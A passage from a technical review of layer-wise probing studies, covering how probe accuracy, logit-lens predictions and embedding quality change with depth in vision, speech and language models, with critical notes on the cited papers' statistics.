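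A curve that improves in unequal steps is still monotone, and Shi and colleagues' three typical curves all improve with depth. But reversals do occur. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) used another measure of class separation and found that complex image sets such as CIFAR-10 first need "preparatory" transformations, which leave separation unchanged or temporarily make it worse. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) applied permutation tests, which compare a result with what shuffled data would give. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the changes in separation were significant in the third and fourth convolutional layers. A non-significant result at another layer could mean that the layer made no improvement or that the test missed a small one.

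### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, usually along with a class token. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) studies three vision transformers pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs: ViT-S and ViT-B, with 12 blocks each, and ViT-L, with 24. The paper describes a "Cliff-Plateau-Climb" pattern across depth in how similar an image's patch tokens are to each other. This is different from how well a probe can classify the image, so the pattern does not by itself show that task information drops, levels off and recovers.

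To measure this similarity, Krishna Kumar subtracts the average patch vector and takes the mean cosine between pairs of patches. The sharp drop occurs before the first block, when the model adds position vectors to the patches, and takes similarity from about 0.02 to slightly below zero in all three models. Similarity then stays near zero for several blocks. Only ViT-L has a clear rise that lasts to the end of the network, where similarity reaches 0.11. In ViT-S it peaks at 0.084 in the middle and falls back to 0.012, and in ViT-B it never exceeds 0.014 after the first block.

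Krishna Kumar also trained linear probes on the class token after every block, and their accuracy rose at every step in all three models. The blocks are numbered from 0:

| Block | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 38.3% | 23.5% |
| 9 | 56.8% | 72.4% | 32.4% |
| 11 | 78.8% | 84.2% | 39.8% |
| 15 | – | – | 47.5% |
| 18 | – | – | 59.3% |
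| 21 | – | – | 82.2% |
| 23 | – | – | 85.5% |

In a control with shuffled training labels, accuracy never exceeded 0.2%, so the probes weren't finding patterns in noise. The 45 rising steps make this one of the cleanest examples of a monotone trend, but a few are too small to be certain they are real increases. For example, ViT-L gains only 0.64 points at its last block. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images. With that many images, the ViT-L gain would be significant in a paired test if exactly one of the two probes was right on 5% of them, but not if it was 10%.

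The steps are also far from equal. ViT-L gains 10 points between blocks 12 and 17, then 29 points over the next four blocks. From the first layer to the last, ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L gain 75.8, 81.9 and 83.4 points. The paper's summary lists these first-to-last "task gains" as 32.2, 34.1 and 29.5 points, but those figures match the gains over blocks 8 to 10 in ViT-S, 7 to 9 in ViT-B and 18 to 21 in ViT-L.

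Krishna Kumar argues that ViT-L uses its depth inefficiently, because it takes until block 18 to reach roughly the accuracy that ViT-B has at block 8. But these blocks are at similar relative depths, 79% of the way through ViT-L and 75% of the way through ViT-B. The "non-monotonic scaling" in the title refers to how evenly the class averages are arranged in the last layer. They are most even in ViT-B, although ViT-L has the highest final probe accuracy.

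The study also reports that attention increasingly bypasses the class token. In ViT-B, a measure of the token's centrality in the attention network falls from 0.502 to 0.004, while its probe accuracy rises from 2% to 84%. These results are compatible because other tokens can stop attending to the class token while it keeps collecting information from them.

### Reading a language model's prediction early

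A language model trained to predict the next token already has a readout for that task, its output head. The logit lens applies this head to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining blocks didn't exist:

p_l = softmax(U · Norm(x(l))).

Here x(l) is the vector at one position after block l, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and U is the output head's weight matrix. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary without further training. The experimenter can score these probabilities by their cross-entropy on the true next token, or compare them with the model's final prediction.

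The logit lens works only if an intermediate layer stores its prediction in the same coordinates as the last one. If a middle layer represented the correct answer perfectly but in rotated coordinates, the output head would misread it. Belrose, Furman and colleagues addressed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their tuned lens adds a learned affine map for each layer:

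p_l = softmax(U · Norm(A_l x(l) + b_l)).

The model stays frozen while training adjusts A_l and b_l to make the early prediction match the final one. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's output made no sense before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions from earlier layers.

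With the tuned lens, predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output, and Belrose and colleagues report "each successive layer achieving lower perplexity". Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The tuned lens result is the language-model counterpart of Alain and Bengio's, but they trained their probes on the true labels, while the tuned lens is trained to match the last layer's predictions. This training doesn't reward the lens for picking up information in a middle layer that the model later fails to use. A smooth approach to the final prediction is therefore partly a result of the method. The perplexity scores are more informative because they compare the predictions with the actual text.

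In newer models, the logit lens shows predictions approaching the final output much later. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one, and recorded where it fell below half its maximum. In the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, this happened 93% of the way through the network on all three of their test sets. Earlier layers may still contain a usable prediction, because the logit lens can't distinguish a missing prediction from one in different coordinates.

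### The law of next-token prediction

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, proposed a formula for language models like the one for classifiers. They number each token by its place in the model's vocabulary and use a linear regression to predict the next token's number from the vector at the current position. The prediction residual, PR, is the share of variance that the regression fails to explain, or 1 − R². Leaving out the embedding layer, they found

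PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) PR_1.

For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993. The model has 12 blocks, so the residual at the last block is 0.993¹¹ = 0.93 times the residual at the first. Together, the nearly equal steps remove only 7% of the unexplained variance. He and Su report similar straight lines on a logarithmic scale for models from the GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi families, and for RWKV and Mamba, which aren't transformers.

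The target is odd, however, because if the correct token is number 5,000, a prediction of 5,001 counts as almost perfect even if that token is an unrelated word. The usual method of building a vocabulary adds tokens in an order related to how often they occur, so the regression may partly be predicting how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, the equal steps became unclear, although the residual still tended to fall with depth.

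Their choice of text also favoured the law, because for each model they used whichever of eight datasets gave the strongest correlation between log PR and depth. When they retested four models on a less suitable dataset, the general downward trend remained, but the steps were no longer equal. The same happened when they replaced PR with separation fuzziness.

The pattern also depends on whether the network was trained on the task being probed. In an untrained network, the residual may rise with depth. In Pythia-1B, equal steps appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. They didn't appear when He and Su used next-token prediction to probe BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in masked words. Probing these models for masked words instead produced a noisy version of the law. T5, an encoder–decoder model, didn't follow the law even on its own training task.

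He and Su also used the same vectors to predict other tokens. In four models, the residual for the next token fell with depth, while the residuals for the current and previous tokens rose. Those tokens became harder to recover linearly, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in many such models the vector still identifies the whole prompt.

### Late layers that change little

He and Su conclude that every layer is equally important, and that a model reaches half its predictive ability by the middle layer. This is true only if log PR is the measure of ability. Work on effective depth, the number of layers that do more than refine an existing prediction, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Hu and colleagues report that Csordás, Manning and Potts introduced the concept in 2025, after finding that the second half of the layers in language models mostly refine existing representations.

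Hu and colleagues measured the cosine between what each block adds and the residual stream it adds to. A negative value means that the block partly erases what is there, and a positive one that it strengthens it. They took the point where the average turns from negative to positive as the effective depth. As a share of all layers, it was as follows in the instruct models:

| Qwen2.5 model | HellaSwag (everyday text) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME24 (competition mathematics) |
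|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The share changes little with model size, and harder problems don't consistently use more layers. Versions of the models trained to reason at length don't use more of their depth either. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models gain from writing out more steps rather than from computing more per token. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For example, the logit-lens measure gives one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model an effective depth of 20 layers on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME24 and 1 on GSM8K.

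They also skipped one layer at a time for part of a prompt and measured how much the later computation changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers and the output much less than skipping one in the first half. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a change made near the output has few layers left to carry it to later positions.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. In most of them, skipping an early layer changed later layers more than skipping a late one did, and this difference grew with model size. At 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. In ESM3, however, skipping layers in the first half also tended to have small effects.

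Such late layers should produce a long, shallow stretch near the end of a layer curve. The loss may still fall at every layer, but possibly by too little to distinguish from sampling error. A small step can still matter, as *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found by removing layers from language models. The shallow layers mattered most for likelihood (the probability a model gives to a text) and retrieval, while reasoning and text generation depended on the middle and deep layers.

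One possible reason is that small errors add up when a model writes a long answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and each must be right, a model with 99% accuracy per token succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 90% of the time. Measured per token, the same improvement is less than one percentage point.

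## Scores on other tasks in image and speech networks

When a probe's label differs from what the network was trained to predict, the probe's score often peaks before the last layer. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* provides the clearest contrast because it probed the same networks for both snakes and texture boundaries, where a finely textured region meets a smooth one. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with about 45% accuracy on held-out images. Probes for snakes improved with depth. Seventeen of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of snake, so the networks had to learn to separate snakes from everything else. Their training didn't require them to detect texture boundaries, and probe accuracy on that label peaked in the middle of the network and fell after the third of its four stages.

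The snake curve was measured on 170 validation images, but the texture curve was measured on only 20. One image therefore changes the texture score by five points, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is about nine points. Averaging over five networks doesn't remove this error, because all five were tested on the same images. The texture label may also favour middle layers because of how its examples were chosen. The experimenters took the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another classifier, InceptionV1, and a concept defined this way may well be easiest to read from the middle layers of other image classifiers.

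### The tunnel effect

Larger experiments show the same split between the training task and other tasks. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks (MLPs), VGGs and ResNets on sets of small photographs. They found the first layer where a linear probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, and they call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

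| Network | Training data | Where the tunnel starts |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 |

Making the MLP deeper didn't move the start of the tunnel, so the extra layers only made the tunnel longer. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. Probe accuracy on the training task can still rise inside the tunnel, because in a network with a final accuracy of 90%, the tunnel starts at the first layer where a probe reaches 85.5%.

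Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there to the output. The representations also lost dimensions. They counted the directions whose variance was at least a thousandth of the largest, and in the MLP and VGG this count fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Directions that separate ships from frogs may be of little use for separating apples from clocks. The information needed for the new task may remain in low-variance directions that the probe barely uses.

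The tunnel layers' contribution to the original task is disputed. Masarczyk and colleagues found that resetting these layers to their starting weights greatly reduced accuracy, even though training had changed those weights relatively little. But they could swap tunnels between tasks. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. On the first task, the first extractor reached 92.0% accuracy with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel saved after the second task.

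In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, split into two tasks of 50. This time, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with larger ones, so the tunnel layers in these networks had learned something specific to their task. Tunnels may be interchangeable only on easy problems with few classes.

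### When a tunnel forms

Harun and colleagues also tested which choices of data and architecture produce a tunnel. They trained 64 networks, mostly on the 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes for the training task and eight other datasets. Their main measure is the share of transfer accuracy that the network retains:

r = 100 × (accuracy at the layer before the output head) / (accuracy at the best layer)

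If the best layer reaches 60% on a new dataset and the layer before the head reaches 48%, r is 48/60, or 80%. Because r can't exceed 100%, noise in the scores can only make the late layers look worse.

On average over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and only four retained 95% or more. Paired comparisons gave the following averages:

| Change | r before | r after |
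|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Remove the first two pooling steps from a VGG trained on small images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Use a 17-layer VGG instead of an 11-layer one | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Use a ResNet-34 instead of an 11-layer VGG | 87.2% | 62.8% |

Harun and colleagues use the last comparison to measure the effect of having more weights per training image, but a ResNet-34 is also much deeper and has a different structure, so the first three comparisons are easier to interpret. In another experiment, Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and increased the number of classes from 10 to 100, which greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per class had much less effect. Raising the resolution from 32 to 224 pixels had a statistically significant but small effect on r.

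The results also cast doubt on the original account of where the tunnel begins. In a 17-layer VGG trained on small images, average accuracy on the new datasets started to fall at layer 9, but the training-task probe didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. For several layers, accuracy on the training task was still rising while accuracy on the new datasets fell. The decline can therefore begin before the classes are separable.

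Harun and colleagues tested eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and found a weak tunnel in the two ResNet-50s and none in the other six. They propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it takes up the whole network. They count a loss of up to 5% as negligible, so a network with no tunnel by their measure may still show a small decline. Their new datasets were also mostly photographs of objects, animals and plants, similar to those in ImageNet.

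### Does autoregressive training cause the peak?

The training objective might also explain why some curves peak early. An autoregressive model predicts each part of its input from the parts before it. Image GPT (2020) predicts an image's pixels in sequence, and AIM (2024) predicts patches. Batra and colleagues list both models, and the autoregressive video model Toto, among those whose intermediate layers work best.

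*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, the paper that introduced image GPT, suggested that the earlier layers of such a model gather context from the surrounding pixels to build a description of the whole image, and the later layers use that description to predict the next pixel. A probe for the kind of object would then do best between these two phases, because the exact shade of the next pixel is only weakly related to whether the image shows a cat.

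*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly of language models, also compared AIM, an autoregressive image transformer, with four image transformers that aren't autoregressive. ViT learns from labelled images, BEiT and MAE learn to fill in hidden patches, and DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to altered copies of an image. On ImageNet, probe accuracy rose from each layer to the next in all four, while AIM's accuracy peaked at intermediate layers.

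AIM's vectors also became concentrated in fewer directions in the middle of the network, as happens in autoregressive language models. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training causes the compression and the peak, whether the data are text or images. But AIM was the only autoregressive model in their comparison, and it differs from the others in other ways besides its training objective.

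The choice of ImageNet is a bigger problem because it was in the training data of the models in this comparison, as Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer by layer, module by module*. They took a supervised ViT with 86 million weights, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other benchmarks. The late layers did well on flowers, but on blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then declined. This ViT isn't autoregressive, so a model doesn't have to be autoregressive for accuracy to peak before the last layer.

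When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on each benchmark, the best layer moved to the end of the network. They attribute the earlier decline to distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the probing images. However, fine-tuning introduces new labels as well as new images, so either could have restored the rise. The concept experiment suggests that a change of label can be enough.

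### Unfamiliar images and harder tasks

In a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with the same labels but increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. Averaged over 15 models, the depth where probes scored best moved earlier as the damage got worse. This is good evidence that unfamiliar images can shift the peak, but it tests whether a probe fitted to clean images still works on damaged ones, so a late layer might still separate the damaged images well with a different boundary.

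The same study compared 18 datasets and found that the advantage of the best location over the last layer's output grew with the difficulty of the dataset (a rank correlation of 0.87). "Location" here includes the depth and the choice of eight outputs within each block. Part of the correlation is built in, since a model that already scores 99.6% can gain at most 0.4 points. For the ViT with 307 million weights, the picture changes if one looks at the share of errors removed:

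| Dataset | Accuracy at the last layer | Gain at the best location | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 89.9% | 5.4 points | 53% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.5% | 1.9 points | 54% |
| Sketches | 45.1% | 7.3 points | 13% |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 2.1% | 2.7 points | 3% |

The largest gain in points is on a hard dataset, but the largest relative improvements are on easy ones. Selection also inflates the gains, because Odonnat and colleagues used test accuracy to choose each best location, from 192 locations in a model with 24 blocks. They call these gains upper bounds and describe their findings about difficulty as observational.

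Depth mattered less than the choice of output within the block. Choosing the best layer of the residual stream gave 32% of the possible gain on average, while choosing the best layer of the feed-forward network's activations, the values just after its nonlinear function, gave 78%. These activations are usually wider than the residual stream, which can help a probe, but width alone doesn't explain the result. In the earlier study of the 86-million-weight ViT, the values just before the nonlinear function were as wide as the activations, but their best accuracy beat the residual stream's on only 4 of 11 benchmarks, compared with 8 for the activations. This is expected if an affine map can't add linearly usable information but a nonlinear function can.

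The two studies differ on the best place to read these activations. In the earlier study, the activations' accuracy on damaged images fell sharply in the last layers, whereas in the larger study the last layer was most often the best location. The earlier study used the class token and the larger one averaged over image patches, which may explain some of the difference.

The larger study also gives evidence against the autoregressive explanation, because an autoregressive model had its best features at the end more often than a classifier did. The autoregressive model was AIMv2, a successor to AIM that generates image patches and text. In the version with 307 million weights, the last layer's activations scored as well as those from the best location, to the nearest tenth of a point, on 8 of the 18 datasets, compared with none for the supervised ViT of the same size.

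However, AIMv2 has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that generates the output, and Odonnat and colleagues probed only the encoder. If the last stages of an autoregressive model mainly turn a description of the image into predictions, much of that conversion may happen in AIMv2's decoder, which the measured curve does not cover.

### Where the measured network ends

Many other image models have parts that are discarded after training. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give matching items similar vectors and non-matching items different ones. SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020, uses two altered copies of an image as a matching pair. It passes the network's output through a small extra network, called a projection head, before comparing the copies. Its developers found that a linear classifier was over ten percentage points more accurate on the vectors before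 the head than on those after it.

Their explanation was that the head learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If the two copies differ in colour, for example, a vector that leaves out colour makes them easier to match. But a later task, such as telling apart two species of flower, may require colour. Skean and colleagues cite work by Bordes and others in which removing layers from self-supervised encoders improved accuracy on other tasks.

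Layer curves for such models conventionally end before the head. The last point is therefore an intermediate layer of the network that was trained, and the curve can't show a drop across the head. This may help explain two of the strict rises that Skean and colleagues report, those in DINOv2 and MAE. DINOv2 is trained with a projection head and MAE with a decoder, and users normally discard both. Leaving out the head can't explain the rise in BEiT, which has only a linear output layer.

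In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive model to match images with their captions, then used the frozen output of each layer in its main network for several other tasks. The best intermediate layers were close to AIMv2 on questions about images, and close to DINOv2 on tasks that depend on position, such as detecting objects and estimating depth. Performance on almost all these tasks then dropped sharply towards the output. The last layer was especially poor at grounding, which means locating the object that a phrase describes.

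The decline also appeared in models trained without a contrastive objective. DINOv2 performed best in its middle layers on questions that require reading text in an image, and AIMv2 did so on tracking and detection. Bolya and colleagues observed that the drop was smaller for tasks closer to what the model had been trained for. The final features of their contrastive model were poor for locating objects, but a linear probe on them reached 89.5% on ImageNet classification, higher than the other models they compared it with.

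Some of the probes were nonlinear. For object detection, Bolya and colleagues trained a full detection network on top of each layer, and for questions about images they trained a language model. This makes the decline in the later layers more striking, though the position of the peak may depend on the readout.

Bolya and colleagues then traced how the detection curve changed as they improved the training recipe for a smaller model with 24 blocks. Together, the changes raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Two changes that help a model fit the contrastive objective, a larger batch and a different optimiser with a higher learning rate, didn't improve the best layer. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the last six or so blocks act as a decoder that turns general features into the single vector needed for matching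 captions. Giving the model a separate attention block to build that vector moved the best layer deeper, as one would expect if the main network then did less of the decoding.

Further training could also move the useful features to the end of the network. Training with a language model produced a version suited to questions about images. Another version, suited to spatial tasks, came from training the last layer to reproduce the model's own intermediate features and another model's information about position. As with fine-tuning in the ViT, the peak moved when the training objective changed.

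### Speech

In speech models, the exact training target can affect how scores change in the last layers. In wav2vec 2.0, a convolutional network first turns the sound wave into about 50 vectors per second. The model hides some of these vectors and passes the sequence through a transformer. For each hidden vector, the transformer is trained to pick out a simplified version of it from among incorrect options. Since these targets are made from the same convolutional output that the transformer takes as input, its last layers have to produce something close to what its first layer received.

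In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), Pasad, Chou and Livescu mainly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare each layer of the model with acoustic features, speech sounds and words. When the labels are coded as zeros and ones, CCA finds directions that separate the classes, so it measures something close to what a linear probe measures.

They found that the transformer's layers first grow less like its input and then become more like it again, as in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Acoustic detail is strongest in the early layers. Information about speech sounds peaks later, followed by the identity and meaning of words, and the order reverses towards the output. A test for speech sounds or words therefore gives a curve that rises and then falls, even though the model is getting closer to solving its training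 task. The middle-layer peak that Choi and colleagues found for spoken words in XLS-R, a multilingual model trained in the same way, fits this pattern.

HuBERT has a very similar architecture but a different training target. Its developers sort short stretches of speech into clusters, and the model predicts the cluster of each masked stretch. The first round of training uses clusters of simple acoustic features. The next uses clusters of vectors from an intermediate layer of the first-round model. These clusters correspond much more closely to speech sounds, so training the model to predict them favors keeping phonetic information in the late layers.

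In a 2023 comparison of several speech models, Pasad, Shi and Livescu found that the curves depended on the training objective. HuBERT's later layers kept more information about sounds and words than those of wav2vec 2.0, and didn't become more like the input again in the same way. Both models learn by filling in hidden speech, so knowing that a model is "self-supervised" or uses "masked prediction" isn't enough to predict the shape of its curve. One also needs to know what the model is trained to predict for the hidden parts.

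Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech replaces the acoustic target with letters. Pasad, Chou and Livescu found that this changed the last layers most. Their representations no longer became more similar to the input, and information about words stayed high in layers closer to the output. The pretrained weights of the last layers might be a poor starting point for transcription if they are specialised for the acoustic target. The researchers tested this by giving the last few layers new random weights before fine-tuning, and the model made fewer transcription errors when little labelled speech was available.

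## Scores on other tasks in language models

Language models learn to predict words, but most probes test for something else, such as grammar, sentiment or truth. Scores on these tasks seldom rise all the way to the last layer. The layer where they peak depends on the task, the training objective and how the experimenter combines a layer's token vectors into one.

### Early probes of BERT

In 2019, several groups tested what information can be extracted from each layer of BERT. Li and Subramani summarize the findings as a hierarchy, with surface features and word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning and context in the upper layers. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah found this order with sentence-level tasks in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* Liu, Gardner and colleagues compared BERT with the recurrent ELMo in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability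 of Contextual Representations*. ELMo's first layer above the word vectors was the most useful for other tasks. The transformers showed no steady trend across layers, and their best layers were usually in the middle.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found in *BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline* that parts of speech became accessible first, then sentence structure, then the roles that words play in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while meaning was spread over many.

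Part of their evidence came from cumulative scores instead of an ordinary layer curve. They gave each probe a weighted mix of all layers up to a certain depth and measured how much each added layer improved the score. Like the conditional gain, this score can't fall if there is enough data. The order therefore describes where information becomes accessible, and a linear probe on the last layer alone might still do badly.

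### The training objective and the fate of the current word

Voita, Sennrich and Titov offered an explanation for the shapes of these curves in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They trained the same architecture on the same data with different objectives. In the model that predicted the next word, information about the current word decreased with depth as the prediction of the next one formed. In the model that filled in masked words, each vector first gained information about the context and lost some information about its own word. The late layers then recovered that information, as one would expect, since the masked objective is to predict the word at the same position. The translation model's encoder doesn't have to predict anything at each position, and its vectors kept more information about the current word throughout.

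In a newer study, Li and Subramani tested 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy declined towards the last layer in every model. DeBERTa-v3-Large had the steepest fall, from about 90% to 30%. It is trained to detect which words in a text are replacements, which does little to make its late layers rebuild the original word. The fall is therefore consistent with Voita and colleagues' account.

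Probes for inflection, such as tense or number, stayed between 90% and 100% accurate at nearly every layer in most languages. Information about word form is available early, as the 2019 studies found, but unlike in the account based on BERT, it isn't replaced by syntax and meaning in later layers. The identity of the word becomes harder to decode.

Li and Subramani also conclude, on weaker evidence, that later layers encode word identity in an increasingly nonlinear way. In their comparison across languages, a small neural network identified dictionary forms less accurately than the linear probe did, by 0.2 to 0.5, and the difference shrank with depth. But the network's hidden layer had only 64 units to separate thousands of forms, and the difference could have shrunk just because the linear probe got worse.

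### Middle layers on 32 embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues made the best-known case for middle layers. They used each layer's output to represent a whole text as one vector, then tested these vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): 10 on classification, 9 on sentence similarity, 6 on clustering, 4 on reranking search results and 3 on classifying pairs of texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

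Some of this lead is probably luck, because Skean and colleagues don't describe choosing the best layer on separate data. Even if all layers were equally good, at least one earlier layer would usually outscore the last by chance, so finding a better earlier layer in nearly every task is weak evidence by itself.

The size of the lead is more informative. If 24 layers are equally good and their scores have independent errors of one point, picking the best-scoring layer on a single task produces a lead of about 1.9 points by chance. Choosing one layer for all 32 tasks reduces this to about 0.3 points, because the errors partly average out. Chance could therefore explain much of a 2% improvement, but not a 16% improvement.

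Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the 32 tasks on a wider set of larger decoder-only models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where it was 10% to 20% better than in the early and late layers. The peak fell in this range consistently across models, which random errors wouldn't cause.

Studies that choose the layer on separate data have mixed results. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used a validation set to find the best layer for recovering properties of a model's input. The best layer was usually an earlier one, but the last layer typically did about as well.

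*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the best layer on test data, in models of brain recordings. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 combinations, the chosen layer's apparent lead over the output became a deficit of more than 0.01. A real lead remained in 11. The largest was 0.202, but an untrained copy of that model had a similar curve, so the lead came from the architecture. These numbers may not carry over to text, where test sets are often larger, but they show that choosing the layer on test data can explain some middle-layer peaks but not all.

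The best layer can also be very close to the end. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used prompts to extract text vectors from LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The last layer was never the best, but the second-to-last was the best or close to it. This result supports skipping the last layer, but not the idea that useful information is concentrated in the middle.

Fine-tuning for embedding tasks can remove even that advantage. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), jina-embeddings-v4, a model that represents text and images, scored more than 2.5 points higher at its final layer than at any other. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, the scores for layers 4 to 28 were within 0.8 points of each other. The experiment kept one summary vector from the final layer and varied only which layer the token vectors came from, so it probably understates how much the layers differ.

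### How the readout moves the peak

Batra and colleagues compared readouts across 25 models and 13 datasets. Each of their 617 curves is for one combination of model, dataset, readout and type of probe. They divided each network into thirds and recorded where the best layer fell:

| Readout | Curves | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
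| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Mean over tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Sentence pair | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

Mean-pooled curves peaked early more often than special-token curves, even when only classification tasks are compared. This restriction matters because the readouts weren't all used on the same tasks. Every mean-pooled curve is for a classification task, such as identifying a text's topic or sentiment, and scores on these tasks might peak early with any readout. In the 12 encoder models without sentence training, 54 of 96 mean-pooled curves peaked in the first third. With the special token, at most 11 of 107 classification curves peaked that early.

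This difference fits what the two readouts start with, since a bag of words already helps to recognise a topic and a constant special token doesn't.

The choice of readout can reverse the result within the same models. Batra and colleagues tested two T5-based sentence encoders, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors. On classification, their scores peaked at a median of 8% of the way through the network with mean pooling and 83% with the last token.

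For decoder-only models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a similar split on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The accuracy of a linear probe peaked in the middle of the network. When they used the logit lens to read the answer as text instead, accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat until about halfway and then rose sharply. This rise matches the steady fall in next-token loss towards the output.

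In the encoder models, the last layer was the best in 23.5% of Batra and colleagues' 383 comparisons. That is low for a default choice, but a layer picked at random from a 12-block model and its embedding layer would be the best only 8% of the time. The best layer's average lead of 3.0 points, which selection inflates, hides wide variation across tasks and kinds of model:

| Group | Average lead of the best layer over the last |
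|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.2 points |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 2.2 points |
| Classifying single texts | 5.2 points |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 11.1 points |
| Decoder-only models | 1.6 points |
| Encoders | 3.0 points |
| Encoder–decoder models | 12.4 points |

Batra and colleagues suggest that the last layer is a better default in decoder-only models. However, they tested these models only on multiple-choice questions, where small models score close to chance and no layer can do much better than the others. Their results therefore don't contradict the large middle-layer gains that Skean and colleagues found in decoder-only models on other tasks.

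The 25 models are also small, with 66 to 581 million parameters. An additional test included Qwen3.5-4B, a newer decoder-only model with 4 billion parameters. Its best layer led by 3.8 points on average, but across only six comparisons, again on multiple-choice questions.

In these results, the best layer of BERT or Llama depends on the task and the readout, so a claim about the best layer has to name both. The claim may not hold for another task or readout in the same network.

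### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues connect the middle-layer peak to how widely a text's token vectors spread out. Stack the vectors of one text's tokens as the rows of a matrix Z and compute ZZᵀ, the table of inner products between tokens. Divide the eigenvalues of this table by their total to get shares p_1, p_2 and so on, which add up to one. The prompt entropy is then

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

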